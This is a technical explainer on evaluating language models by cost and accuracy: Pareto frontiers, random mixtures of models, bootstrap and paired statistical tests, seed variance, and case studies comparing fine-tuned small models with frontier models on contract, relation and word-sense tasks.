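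A frontier shows only what somebody has tested. One good new model can remove several points from it, and a wide gap may only mean that nobody tested anything in between. Running the same models at other reasoning efforts would add points. The frontier also depends on the test questions and the prices. Tumkur and colleagues found that a 50% rise in the rent of one GPU, the A100, would make a different GPU the cheapest.

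### What a logarithmic axis does to the picture

Consider three invented models that label text:

| Model | Cost per answer | Accuracy | Cost of a million answers | Errors in a million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.0001 | 94% | $100 | 60,000 |
| B | $0.004 | 94.5% | $4,000 | 55,000 |
| C | $0.01 | 96% | $10,000 | 40,000 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the frontier. On a linear cost axis from zero to one cent, A is almost at the left edge, B is 40% of the way across and C is at the right edge. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal cost ratios. B is then 80% of the way from A to C, because it costs 40 times as much as A and C costs only 2.5 times as much as B.

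B therefore looks much closer to C than to A, but its cost is closer to A's. For a million answers, B costs $3,900 more than A, and C costs $6,000 more than B.

A logarithmic cost axis is still useful when costs differ by factors of tens or hundreds, as they often do between small models and frontier models. On a linear axis, the five cheapest configurations in the data from Tu and colleagues would fall in the leftmost 7% of the plot. But a straight rising line on a logarithmic plot means that costs rise steeply, because each further point of accuracy multiplies the cost by the same factor.

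Readers also need to check the range of the vertical axis, because A and C look far apart on an axis from 93% to 97% but nearly level on one from 0 to 100%.

### Mixing two models at random

Although no single model dominates B, a combination of A and C does. Suppose a program sends each query to C with probability $p$ and to A otherwise. The expected cost and accuracy are

$$c(p) = (1-p)\,c_A + p\,c_C, \qquad a(p) = (1-p)\,a_A + p\,a_C.$$

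The mixture costs as much as B when $p$ is $(0.004 - 0.0001)/(0.01 - 0.0001)$, or about 39%. Its accuracy is then $94 + 0.39 \times 2$, or about 94.8%, compared with B's 94.5%. If the program instead sends a quarter of the queries to C, it matches B's accuracy at $0.0026 per answer, 36% less than B costs.

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixtures trace the straight line from A to C, and B lies below it. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to replace the staircase with a convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. Only the upper-left part of the outline matters here. The paper also uses the random mixture as a baseline for routers, which are programs that learn which queries to send to which model. A router is worth having only if it does better than this baseline.

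B's problem also shows in the cost of each avoided error. Going from A to B costs $3,900 and avoids 5,000 errors, or 78 cents each. Going from B to C costs only 40 cents for each further error avoided. Anyone willing to pay for the first step would also pay for the second, so B is not the best choice at any price of error. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model for Which Role?*, call a frontier point "supported" if it is the best choice at some price, so B is on the frontier but is not supported.

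*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case like B's. The programs tested used language models to write code for 164 problems. Calling GPT-4 once per problem solved 89.6% of them for a total of $1.93. A strategy that began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones when the code failed its example tests solved 85.0% for $0.27. Another, which called GPT-4 up to five times with increasing randomness, solved 93.2% for $2.45. No tested option dominated the single call, but a random mixture of the other two strategies would solve about 91.2% for the same $1.93. The paper therefore leaves the single call off its frontier.

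Random mixing works only under certain conditions:

- **The measures must be averages over queries.** Cost and accuracy are. F1 is a ratio of counts, so a mixture's F1 lies between those of the two models but usually not exactly on the straight line.
- **The cost of a model must fall when it gets fewer queries.** This is true of an API. If C ran on a rented GPU, sending it 39% of the queries would still cost the whole rent, and the mixture would save nothing compared with using C for everything.
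- **Every query must be able to go to either model.** If each answer is due within 200 milliseconds and C takes two seconds, a low average latency doesn't help the queries that go to C.
- **Chance must be an acceptable reason for treating two similar cases differently.** It may be when a company sorts support tickets, but a user whose post was blocked could reasonably object that an identical post went to the other model and was accepted.

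When these conditions hold, the hull is the better guide to what a developer can achieve. Otherwise, the staircase is.

On a logarithmic cost axis, the mixtures no longer lie on a straight line. A straight line from A to C would pass through 95.6% at B's cost, but mixing gives only 94.8%. Plots that join frontier points with straight lines on a logarithmic axis therefore overstate the accuracy that mixing can achieve.

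*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) starts the left end of its hull at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a developer can always choose not to run an agent. On a structured task, the free option has an accuracy above zero, because guessing or always giving the most common answer is right some of the time.

Some papers reduce the hull to a single number. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) uses the hull's average height over a range of costs. For the invented models, this average is 95.0% between A's cost and C's. Extending the range to ten cents raises it to 95.9% although the models are the same, so such averages are comparable only over the same range.

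### Dollars, computation or time

Researchers began to include cost in these comparisons as the number of paid APIs grew. In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) studied 12 commercial APIs, the most expensive of which charged at least 100 times as much as the cheapest. They tried to maximize accuracy while keeping the average cost per query within a budget. Solving that problem for every budget traces a cost-accuracy frontier. One of their tasks was a structured one, classifying news headlines by what they said about the price of gold.

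A year later, Kapoor and colleagues argued that evaluations of agents should always plot accuracy against dollars. In their test, one published coding agent cost $134.50 and solved 88.0% of the problems, fewer than the $2.45 strategy solved. Their 2025 leaderboard covers nine benchmarks, and on average, less than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier.

Dollars are the right measure for someone deciding what to buy. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a misleading chart from the developer Mistral that used active parameters (those a model uses for each token) in place of cost. It showed Mixtral 8x7B as about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, when one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral. But dollar figures go out of date when prices change, as when OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing token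 counts as well, so that readers can recalculate costs at current prices. Token counts are still a poor substitute for cost. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the horizontal axis showed tokens, but in only one when it showed dollars.

Researchers who want to compare the models themselves can count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a model performs. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, December 2025) does this for 19 models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. The usual estimate is $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The paper adds a term for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others, because the computation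 for this step grows with the square of the text's length. In the paper's estimates, attention made up about 2% of the computation at 512 tokens and over half at 32,000, so the $2N$ estimate would miss much of the computation needed to read a long contract.

The frontiers rise and then flatten. On the easier benchmarks, accuracy leveled off below $10^{16}$ operations per query, and on the harder ones it kept rising for longer. Mixture-of-experts models did best when models were compared by operations per query.

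A FLOP count doesn't change with prices, discounts or traffic, so it can be a poor guide to actual cost. Qwen3-30B-A3B performs about 6 billion operations per token under the simple rule and Llama 3.1 8B about 16 billion, but in Patil's measurements they cost the same to run at one request per second. Counting operations also requires knowing a model's architecture, which the owners of most frontier models keep secret. This axis is useful for comparing open models, but it can't show whether a fine-tuned small model is better value than an API.

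Latency matters when a person or another program is waiting. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) draws separate frontiers for cost and time. Tumkur and colleagues found that the H100 GPU was best when answers had to come fast, at $4.62 per million tokens, while the A100 was cheapest, at $0.106. Latency is hard to measure fairly. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their own timings are unreliable because they ran so many agents at once that API rate limits caused delays.

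If a job has a fixed deadline, a developer can discard every operating point that misses it and draw the cost-accuracy frontier from the rest. The resulting plot is easier to read than a three-axis plot, where a point can be on the frontier only because it is fast.

### Drawing the uncertainty

Both coordinates of an operating point are estimates, so Tu and colleagues draw a vertical bar through each point for the uncertainty in the score and a horizontal bar for the uncertainty in the cost. They calculated the bars by bootstrapping. For the score, they drew a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the mean. They did this 10,000 times, and the bar covers the middle 95% of the results. They calculated the cost bars in the same way, but resampled runs instead of tasks.

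| Configuration | Cost per run ($) and 95% interval | Score and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 9.59 (6.99 to 13.05) | 0.431 (0.373 to 0.486) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9.80 (8.57 to 11.09) | 0.393 (0.328 to 0.457) |

GPT-6 Astra dominates Claude Sonnet 5.5 here, but their intervals overlap so much on both axes that a new set of tasks could easily put Sonnet on the frontier.

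Two models may still differ in accuracy when their error bars overlap. Comparing them task by task is a more sensitive test, since all the configurations attempted the same tasks. Tu and colleagues did this for all 78 pairs, with a correction for multiple comparisons, and detected a difference in score in 17 of them, each at least 0.14. Neighbouring points on the frontier are only 0.05 to 0.12 apart, and the tests did not confirm a difference between any two of them. The convex hull is no more certain, because Doubao falls only about 0.001 below the line from DeepSeek to GPT-6 Astra.

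The bars show only sampling uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 refused most of the tasks, so its score is based on 44 of the 100, with a statistical adjustment for their difficulty. If providers billed repeated input at full price instead of the discounted cache price assumed here, Sonnet would be cheaper than GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and would join the frontier.

An evaluator can also account for uncertainty when drawing the frontier. Xie and colleagues lower each quality estimate by one standard deviation and raise each cost estimate by one before checking which points dominate others. A configuration tested on only a few queries has a large standard deviation, so it can't easily reach the frontier by luck. Another option is to recompute the frontier in every bootstrap sample and report how often each configuration is on it.

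## Why can a comparison of single points mislead?

Claims that a small model matches a frontier model often rest on a single cost and accuracy point for each. Each point depends not only on the model but also on choices such as the reasoning effort, prompt, test items and scoring rule. Changing one of these choices can move a point by more than the gap between the two models.

### One model, many points

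Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, gave models a yes-or-no question about a short record. In one example, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, and a draft recommendation is to raise the dose to 25 mg. The draft must also include the previous dose, so that the patient can return to it after a bad reaction. The correct value is 20 mg, but the record also has a field labelled "Previous Dose" with an older value, 15 mg. The model under test reads a criticism of the previous dose given in the draft and decides whether the criticism is right.

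The score is balanced accuracy, the mean of a model's accuracy on cases where the criticism is right and its accuracy on cases where it is wrong, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The table shows the score and the cost per answer, at batch prices, for three models.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0.156 (0.22 cents) | 0.307 (0.04 cents) | 0.824 (0.05 cents) |
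| Low | 0.590 (0.33 cents) | 0.675 (0.05 cents) | 0.849 (0.05 cents) |
| Medium | 0.688 (0.50 cents) | 0.809 (0.10 cents) | 0.894 (0.22 cents) |
| High | 0.700 (0.71 cents) | 0.903 (0.31 cents) | 0.884 (0.23 cents) |
| Extra high | 0.942 (5.56 cents) | – | – |

At low, medium and high effort, GPT-5-mini scores higher than GPT-5.2 and costs less. When each model runs at its best setting, GPT-5.2 scores 0.039 higher but costs 18 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort comes within 0.05 of GPT-5.2's best score for 4% of the cost, and Gemini 3 Pro at low effort beats that score, reaching 0.965 for 0.30 cents. If a fine-tuned small model scored 0.85 on this task, an evaluator who ran GPT-5.2 only at high effort would report an easy win for the small model, while one who ran it only at extra high effort would report a clear loss.

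The 600 answers behind each score come from only 10 examples, each in three versions and asked 20 times. The right value was always in the field labelled "Current", so a model could get a perfect score by matching that label without using the dose information. These results are good evidence of how far a model's score can change with effort, but not of how well these models resolve ambiguous words in general.

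Effort matters much less on some tasks. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick a word's meaning in a given sentence from dictionary senses listed in the prompt. Over 4,861 items, GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 95.6% at the highest setting, while its cost per million items rose from $5,040 to $10,700. GPT-5 Nano gained seven points from low to high effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.4 points from low effort to the highest setting.

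In their main ranking, Philippov and colleagues show each model at its best effort level, so a gap between models can reflect effort as well as ability. For this reason, they also compare models at the same level. At high effort, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.2%, 94.9% and 94.2%. But each company defines its own levels, so two models set to "high" may do quite different amounts of reasoning. It is safer to plot every model at every level and see which points reach the frontier.

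### Unequal preparation

Developers usually train a fine-tuned model on thousands of labelled examples and adjust the training until its score stops rising. The frontier model it is compared with often gets a single prompt with no examples, as in the contract study by Lincoln and colleagues. The gap between their scores therefore reflects differences in effort as well as in model quality.

A better prompt can raise accuracy by several points. Philippov and colleagues compared a short prompt, which contained one sentence and the definitions, with a long one that added the surrounding sentences, synonyms and more usage examples. At high effort, the long prompt raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 91.8% to 94.2% and multiplied its cost by 2.5. GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% with the short prompt and 95.2% with the long one. An evaluator could make the two models tie or put GPT-5.5 ahead by 3.4 points by choosing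 which prompt each model gets.

On the open model Gemma 4 31B, adding only the surrounding sentences and the synonyms to the short prompt recovered 94% of the gain, so length alone doesn't explain it. Requiring the answer in JSON lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

Thresholds can favour the small model too. If it returns a probability, its developer can try many thresholds and report the best score, whereas a frontier model that returns only a verdict, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Airbnb's test, has a single score. If the developer picks the threshold on the test set, the reported score tends to be too high, because it is the highest of several noisy scores. Developers can avoid this by picking the threshold, and likewise the prompt or model, on separate validation examples and using the test set only once.

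Choosing models after seeing their scores can raise the reported result, as Hilbig (2026) shows in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*. The study ran five local models, none fine-tuned, and four API models on 34 political science classification tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or stance. The best single local model had an average F1 of 0.648. Choosing the best local model for each task after seeing the scores raised the average to 0.673. Some of that gain is real, because models have different strengths, and some is luck, so Hilbig treats the higher figure as an upper bound.

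When Hilbig picked the best model of each kind for each task in this way, the API models led by only 0.015 on average, and a local model matched or beat them on 9 of the 34 tasks. Preparation was again unequal, but this time it favoured some of the API models, because OpenAI's ran at medium reasoning effort while the local models ran with reasoning switched off. In the word-sense test, switching reasoning on raised Gemma 4 31B from 92.4% to 93.4% at ten times the cost, so the difference in settings could explain much of Hilbig's 0.015 gap.

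A fair test of a fine-tuned model needs at least these baselines:

- The frontier model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, since the small model also learned from examples.
- The frontier model with a long prompt that contains the definitions and difficult cases from the labelling guide.
- The frontier model at several effort levels, including the lowest.
- A cheap API model. In Hilbig's test, GPT-5.4-nano averaged 0.632 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.660, but 16,425 answers cost about $4 from the first and would cost about $71 from the second at list prices. If the cheap model is good enough, most of the saving is available without any training.
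- The small model before fine-tuning. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the result the training produced.

### Sampling error

Suppose a small model gets 94% of 500 test items right and a frontier model gets 96%. If the two models had answered separate random samples of 500 items, the 95% interval for the difference would be the observed 2 points, plus or minus

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{500} + \frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{500}} = 0.027$$

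or 2.7 points. The true difference could then plausibly lie anywhere from 4.7 points in favour of the frontier model to 0.7 in favour of the small one.

Evaluators nearly always give both models the same items, though, and can use that. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. Suppose the 500 items divide like this:

| | Frontier model right | Frontier model wrong |
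|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 465 | 5 |
| Small model wrong | 15 | 15 |

With $b = 5$ items that only the small model gets right, $c = 15$ that only the frontier model gets right, and $n = 500$, the difference and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n} = 0.02, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}} = 0.0089$$

The 95% interval is now 0.3 to 3.7 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test gives a similar result. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and 20 disagreements would split 15 to 5 or more unevenly only 4% of the time.

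Pairing helps most when the models tend to get the same items wrong. With the same two accuracies but 25 disagreements one way and 15 the other, the interval would be −0.5 to 4.5 points, hardly narrower than the unpaired one. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from two published accuracies, so they can't calculate the paired interval unless the evaluator also releases the individual answers or a table like the one above.

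Philippov and colleagues used paired tests to compare their leading models, each at its best effort level. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.2% (Claude Opus 4.8 answered the 6% of items that Fable 5 declined). The paired interval for the difference was −0.14 to 0.95 points, about a third narrower than an unpaired interval would be. GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.68 points, with an interval of 0.08 to 1.28, which no longer excludes zero after correcting for three comparisons. So even with almost 5,000 items, the test doesn't establish an order among the top three.

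Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Items from the same document often aren't, because a model that misreads a contract may get several questions about it wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested models on 2,091 judgments, but these concern only 123 contracts, with 17 judgments for each. If $n$ answers come in groups of $m$, and answers within a group have correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

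$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce 2,091 judgments to the equivalent of about 800. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by resampling whole contracts when they calculate intervals. Ekekezie's 600 trials are an extreme case, and the paper puts the effective sample at the 10 underlying examples when the question is how a model would do on new ones.

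Hilbig advises researchers to label 100 to 300 of their own cases and try several models on them. That is enough to rule out poor models and find formatting failures, but not to confirm a gap of one or two points. With 200 items, the unpaired margin of error in the 94% and 96% example grows to 4.3 points.

### How much worse is acceptable?

A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two models are equally good, though it is often read that way. A small test finds no significant difference between almost any two models. On the 307 hardest items in the word-sense test, Philippov and colleagues found no significant difference among the top three models, but they calculate that they could have missed a true gap of up to about seven points.

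A company that wants to replace a frontier model needs evidence that the small model is not much worse, which a non-inferiority test provides. Before looking at the results, the evaluator chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. The small model passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference in accuracy (small model minus frontier model) lies above $-\delta$.

In the paired example, that interval runs from −3.7 to −0.3 points. The small model passes with a margin of four points but fails with a margin of three. It can pass despite being significantly worse because the test allows a tolerable loss. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the interval could make almost any model pass.

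The price of error suggests a margin. If the small model saves half a cent per answer and a wrong answer costs a dollar, it can afford to be wrong on an extra 0.5% of answers before the saving is gone. Small margins need large test sets, however. If two models are equally accurate and disagree in correctness on a share $q$ of items, an 80% chance of passing takes about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,q}{\delta^2}$$

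items. With disagreement on 4% of items, as in the example, a margin of two points requires about 800 and a margin of one point about 3,100. Half a point would take more than 12,000, which is a lot of labelling for lawyers.

### Training runs also vary

A fine-tuned model's score depends partly on the random seed used in training, and a larger test set doesn't remove that variation. The seed is a number that determines the random part of LoRA's starting values and the order of the training examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The scores on 1,000 test questions were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Sampling error on a test of that size is about 3.4 points either way, but the highest and lowest scores differed by 7.7 points.

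Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks comparing training data and schedules with one run each, and the variation between repeated runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. By their calculation, reliably detecting a true difference of 6.3 points between two training methods would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and a model that outputs a single label may well vary less than one that reasons at length. But few comparisons of fine-tuned and frontier models quantify this variation.

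Whether the variation matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to deploy a model it has already trained only has to test that model. A reader who wants to know whether the same method would work elsewhere needs results from several seeds. The company also needs them if it will retrain the model each time its policy changes, because any of those runs could score 68.7.

Some differences are large enough to remain despite these problems. The original Qwen model and one fine-tuned version were both 72.9% accurate, but the original generated 1,454 words of reasoning per correct answer and the fine-tuned version generated 239. Across the three seeds, the typical length was between 132 and 152 words, compared with 1,010 for the original model. The version that Kirouane and Petrocheilos released showed a smaller reduction, by a factor of 3.7.

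Billing is by the token, though, and Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, which the original models mostly reasoned in. The released Qwen model still used a third as many tokens as the original. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used 1.6 times as many tokens as its original, although its reasoning was only slightly longer in words.

### The answer key and the scoring rule

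Philippov and colleagues scored the existing answers of several systems against three versions of the answer key. One of the systems was SANDWiCH, a small model trained only for this task.

| Answer key | SANDWiCH | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Revised, 2022 | 86.1% | 91.8% |
| Revised again, 2026 | 85.2% | 95.6% |

The specialist scores slightly higher than the frontier model with the original answer key but ten points lower with the newest, although neither model's answers have changed. For the latest revision, three lexicographers reviewed 363 items where GPT-5.5 had mostly disagreed with the key, so their corrections could only favour readings that a frontier model had already proposed. But the frontier model was already ahead with the 2022 revision, which predates GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5, released after the items were selected for review, also gained 3.3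 points from the latest corrections.

A model trained on flawed labels probably learns some of the flaws, which a test set with the same flaws then counts as correct. When Philippov and colleagues relabelled the standard training texts with a frontier model and retrained three older systems without other changes, their F1 scores rose by several points. A new model with 298 million parameters, trained on the relabelled texts, scored 90.5% against the newest answer key and costs about $0.13 per million items to run, compared with $10,700 for GPT-5.5. The 90.5% may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.5 was involved in both the training labels and the choice of items to review.

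Scoring rules can also make a formatting failure look like a lack of ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of the fine-tuned models they checked did worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When they repeated the questions but asked for only the letter of the answer, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the original. On a structured task, the bias may well favor the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning trains it on the exact format the scorer accepts, while a brief prompt to a frontier model leaves out some of the details.

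Dropping badly formatted replies from the calculation can hide a failure. Hilbig calculates F1 only on usable replies. This made no difference in the main test, where fewer than one in a thousand replies were unusable. But when Hilbig put ten texts into each prompt to save time, Gemma 4 26B returned unusable replies for 72% of the items on one task. An F1 score calculated on the remaining 28% would not reflect those failures.

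### Equal scores, different decisions

Two models that are each 95% accurate on a yes-or-no question may disagree on anywhere from none to 10% of the items. Replacing one with the other could therefore change up to 100,000 outcomes in a million decisions without changing the accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such differences in contract review. Each model read a contract and a statement about it, and decided whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention the matter. For 30 of these questions, the researchers asked each model 12 times, varying whether it saw other statements as well and how many answers it had to give. The decision model Jev and the small language model Qwen-3.5-9B, which was not fine-tuned, had almost the same accuracy:

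| | Jev | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 360 | 286 | 285 |
| Questions with 12 correct answers | 23 | 18 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer 12 times | 5 | 2 |
| Questions with valid answers that changed | 2 | 8 |
| Questions with at least one invalid answer | 0 | 2 |

Jev's answers are more stable, including its wrong ones. The first test had only 30 questions, but a follow-up on 93 more contracts gave similar results. Jev gave the same answer all 12 times on 84 questions, and 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 76 questions, and 6 of those answers were wrong. A company that planned to catch errors by asking twice and comparing the answers would catch few of Jev's errors.

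Accuracy can also stay the same while a single model's answers change. When Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5-4B the other statements about the contract along with the one it had to judge, 9 of its 90 answers changed. Four became right, four became wrong and one changed from one wrong answer to another, so the number of correct answers stayed at 68. The model's answers to the same questions also varied when the request stayed identical, so the extra statements did not cause all of the changes.

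Repeated trials also affect cost comparisons. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Unlike assigning a single label, these tasks take many steps, but the same arithmetic applies.

| Model | Successful trials | Tasks solved in all 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
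| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If every task were equally hard for it, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Qwen3.8-27B's failures are spread across the tasks, since it solved 89% of them at least once.

Cost per success is the cost of a trial divided by the share of trials that succeed. By that measure, Qwen3.8-27B is the better value if a trial costs less than 78% as much as one with Claude Opus 5 (51.7 divided by 66.5). If the company instead measures cost per task that the model solves every time, the limit is 23% (10.9 divided by 47.5). Between those limits, Qwen3.8-27B is the better value by the first measure but not by the second. Cost per success suits a job where a program or a person checks the result and can try again. Where nobody checks, the second measure is closer to what the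 company needs.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on tasks in the same simulated environment, which raised its share of successful trials to 60.8%. They describe it as surpassing the frontier model GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 58.3% of trials. An unpaired 95% interval for that lead, calculated from their standard errors, runs from about −2.7 to 7.6 points, which includes zero. There is much stronger evidence that the tuned model improved on the untuned one, which scored nine points lower.

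## Do fine-tuned small models match frontier models at extracting information?

Information extraction means finding facts in a text and putting them into set fields, such as the parties to a contract or the outcome of a phone call. Three studies from May and June 2026 report that a fine-tuned small model does this at least as well as a frontier model. They cover contracts, relations between people and places, and call transcripts. Only the contract study measured both cost and accuracy for both kinds of model.

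### Contracts

Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, which built Olava Extract. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the 89,517 labels from a frontier model and compared it with five zero-shot frontier models on the 24 contracts that lawyers had labelled.

In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the published scores for the 26 fields. The fourth column corrects the published cost for a likely error, explained below.

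| Model | Macro-F1 | Published cost per contract | Cost with both GPUs charged | Average time per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract, contracts in one batch | 0.81 | $0.018 | $0.036 | 314 s |
| Olava Extract, one contract at a time | 0.81 | $0.147 | $0.293 | 132 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | $0.149 | – | 100 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | $0.187 | – | 93 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | $0.258 | – | 100 s |
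| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | $0.262 | – | 194 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | $0.456 | – | 351 s |

Olava Extract scored 0.842 on micro-F1, and the best frontier model scored 0.820. If each model returned about as many values as there were labels (508), the lead is about 11 correct answers. Lincoln and colleagues ran the test once and published no confidence intervals. Even if all 508 labels were independent, an unpaired 95% interval for the difference would extend about 4.6 points either way, twice the 2.2-point lead.

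The macro-F1 lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.016, and 0.010 of it comes from one field, the renewal notice period. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.750 on that field and every other model scored 1.000. A quarter of the contracts in Onit's development data have a renewal notice period, so the test set probably contains about six such contracts. One or two answers may therefore account for most of the lead.

Results for individual fields are more informative than the ranking. Olava Extract did well on long clauses, scoring 0.887 on termination clauses, for example, where no frontier model exceeded 0.796. It trailed the best model by more than 0.05 on seven fields, all of them dates, durations, payment intervals or sums of money. Every model did badly on the contract's annual value, scoring between 0.250 and 0.476. Lincoln and colleagues did not measure how often the lawyers agreed with one another, so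 the score a careful human reader would get on such a field is unknown.

The published costs appear to be too low by half. The batch of 24 contracts took 387 seconds on two H200 GPUs. At $4.01 per GPU-hour, the cost per contract is

$$\frac{387}{3600} \times \frac{\$4.01}{24} = \$0.018$$

This matches the published figure but includes the cost of only one of the two GPUs. Including both gives $0.036, and raises the cost of processing contracts one at a time from $0.147 to $0.293.

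Olava Extract is still the cheapest option when it processes contracts in a batch, at about a quarter of the cost of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it processes them one at a time, it costs more than four of the five frontier models, although the published figures had made it seem slightly cheaper than all five.

The saving of "78% to 97%" given in the abstract doesn't match the paper's cost table. The batched cost of $0.018 is 88% to 96% below the frontier models' costs. If the cost includes both GPUs, the saving is 76% to 92%.

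That calculation still favors the small model in two ways. First, it uses the full API price, but a company that can wait to process contracts in batches could also get a batch discount from an API. At half price, Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost about 7.5 cents per contract, twice as much as Olava Extract instead of four times. Second, it includes the cost of the GPUs only while they are working, so a company that leaves them running between batches would pay more per contract.

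### Relations between people, places and organizations

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) studies relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names or phrases and picks the relation between them from a list. For example, one sentence says that a man called Headley graduated from Northrop High School, and the correct relation is "educatedAt". Because the names are already marked, the model only has to classify the pair, whereas a full extraction system would also have to find the names.

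The study used nine public datasets. Seven contain general text from news, Wikipedia and the web, and two contain literary text from biographies and novels. The number of possible relations ranges from 4 to 268, depending on the dataset.

Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned five open models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters, using LoRA on weights compressed to 4 bits each. They trained each model on general data, on literary data and on an equal mixture of the two, with at most 200,000 examples per run. They trained each version with and without two worked examples in the prompt, producing 30 models. The whole project took about 600 hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

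The main measure is micro-F1 over the actual relations. It gives no credit for correctly answering that no listed relation holds, which is the right answer for 79% of the test items in one dataset, TACRED. The table shows some of the best fine-tuned models and the two frontier models, with estimated processing time per sentence.

| Model and training data | F1, general | F1, literary | Time on the GPU | Time on a desktop CPU |
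|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, mixture | 0.747 | 0.760 | 18 ms | 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general | 0.828 | – | 22 ms | 180 ms |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general | 0.844 | – | 45 ms | 900 ms |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mixture | 0.827 | 0.825 | 45 ms | 900 ms |
| SmolLM3-3B, literary | – | 0.833 | 45 ms | 850 ms |
| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 0.693 | 0.578 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, zero-shot | 0.662 | 0.530 | – | – |

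Averaged over all nine datasets, GPT-5.4 scored 0.667 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.632. The Llama model trained on the mixture scored 0.826, and even the smallest model scored 0.750. At 45 milliseconds per sentence, one consumer GPU would process about 80,000 sentences an hour. Christou and Tsoumakas give no dollar costs, so these models can't be placed on a cost-accuracy plot.

Sampling error can't explain leads this large. The best Llama model leads GPT-5.4 by 0.151 on general text, with a 95% interval of 0.145 to 0.156. The fine-tuned models were each trained only once, so the small differences among them are much less certain.

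Part of the fine-tuned models' lead comes from unequal prompts. All but one of the fine-tuned models in the table saw two worked examples with each test sentence, while the frontier models saw none. Without examples, the best version of Llama-3.2-3B still scored 0.821 on general text, well ahead of GPT-5.4. But the best version of Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.714, only 0.021 ahead of GPT-5.4, and the best version of SmolLM2-360M scored 0.555, well behind it. The claim that a model with under a billion parameters clearly beats GPT-5.4 on general text therefore depends on examples that GPT-5.4 didn't get.

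The frontier models also ran with settings that suited quick, cheap answers. They received the names of the allowed relations but no definitions, and could write at most 64 tokens. GPT-5.4 ran at its default effort, with no reasoning. On literary text, 13% of its answers were not valid labels, which an API setting that restricts output to the allowed labels would have prevented. Christou and Tsoumakas excluded a third frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because fewer than 11% of its answers on the general datasets were valid. It may have spent all 64 tokens on reasoning before answering.

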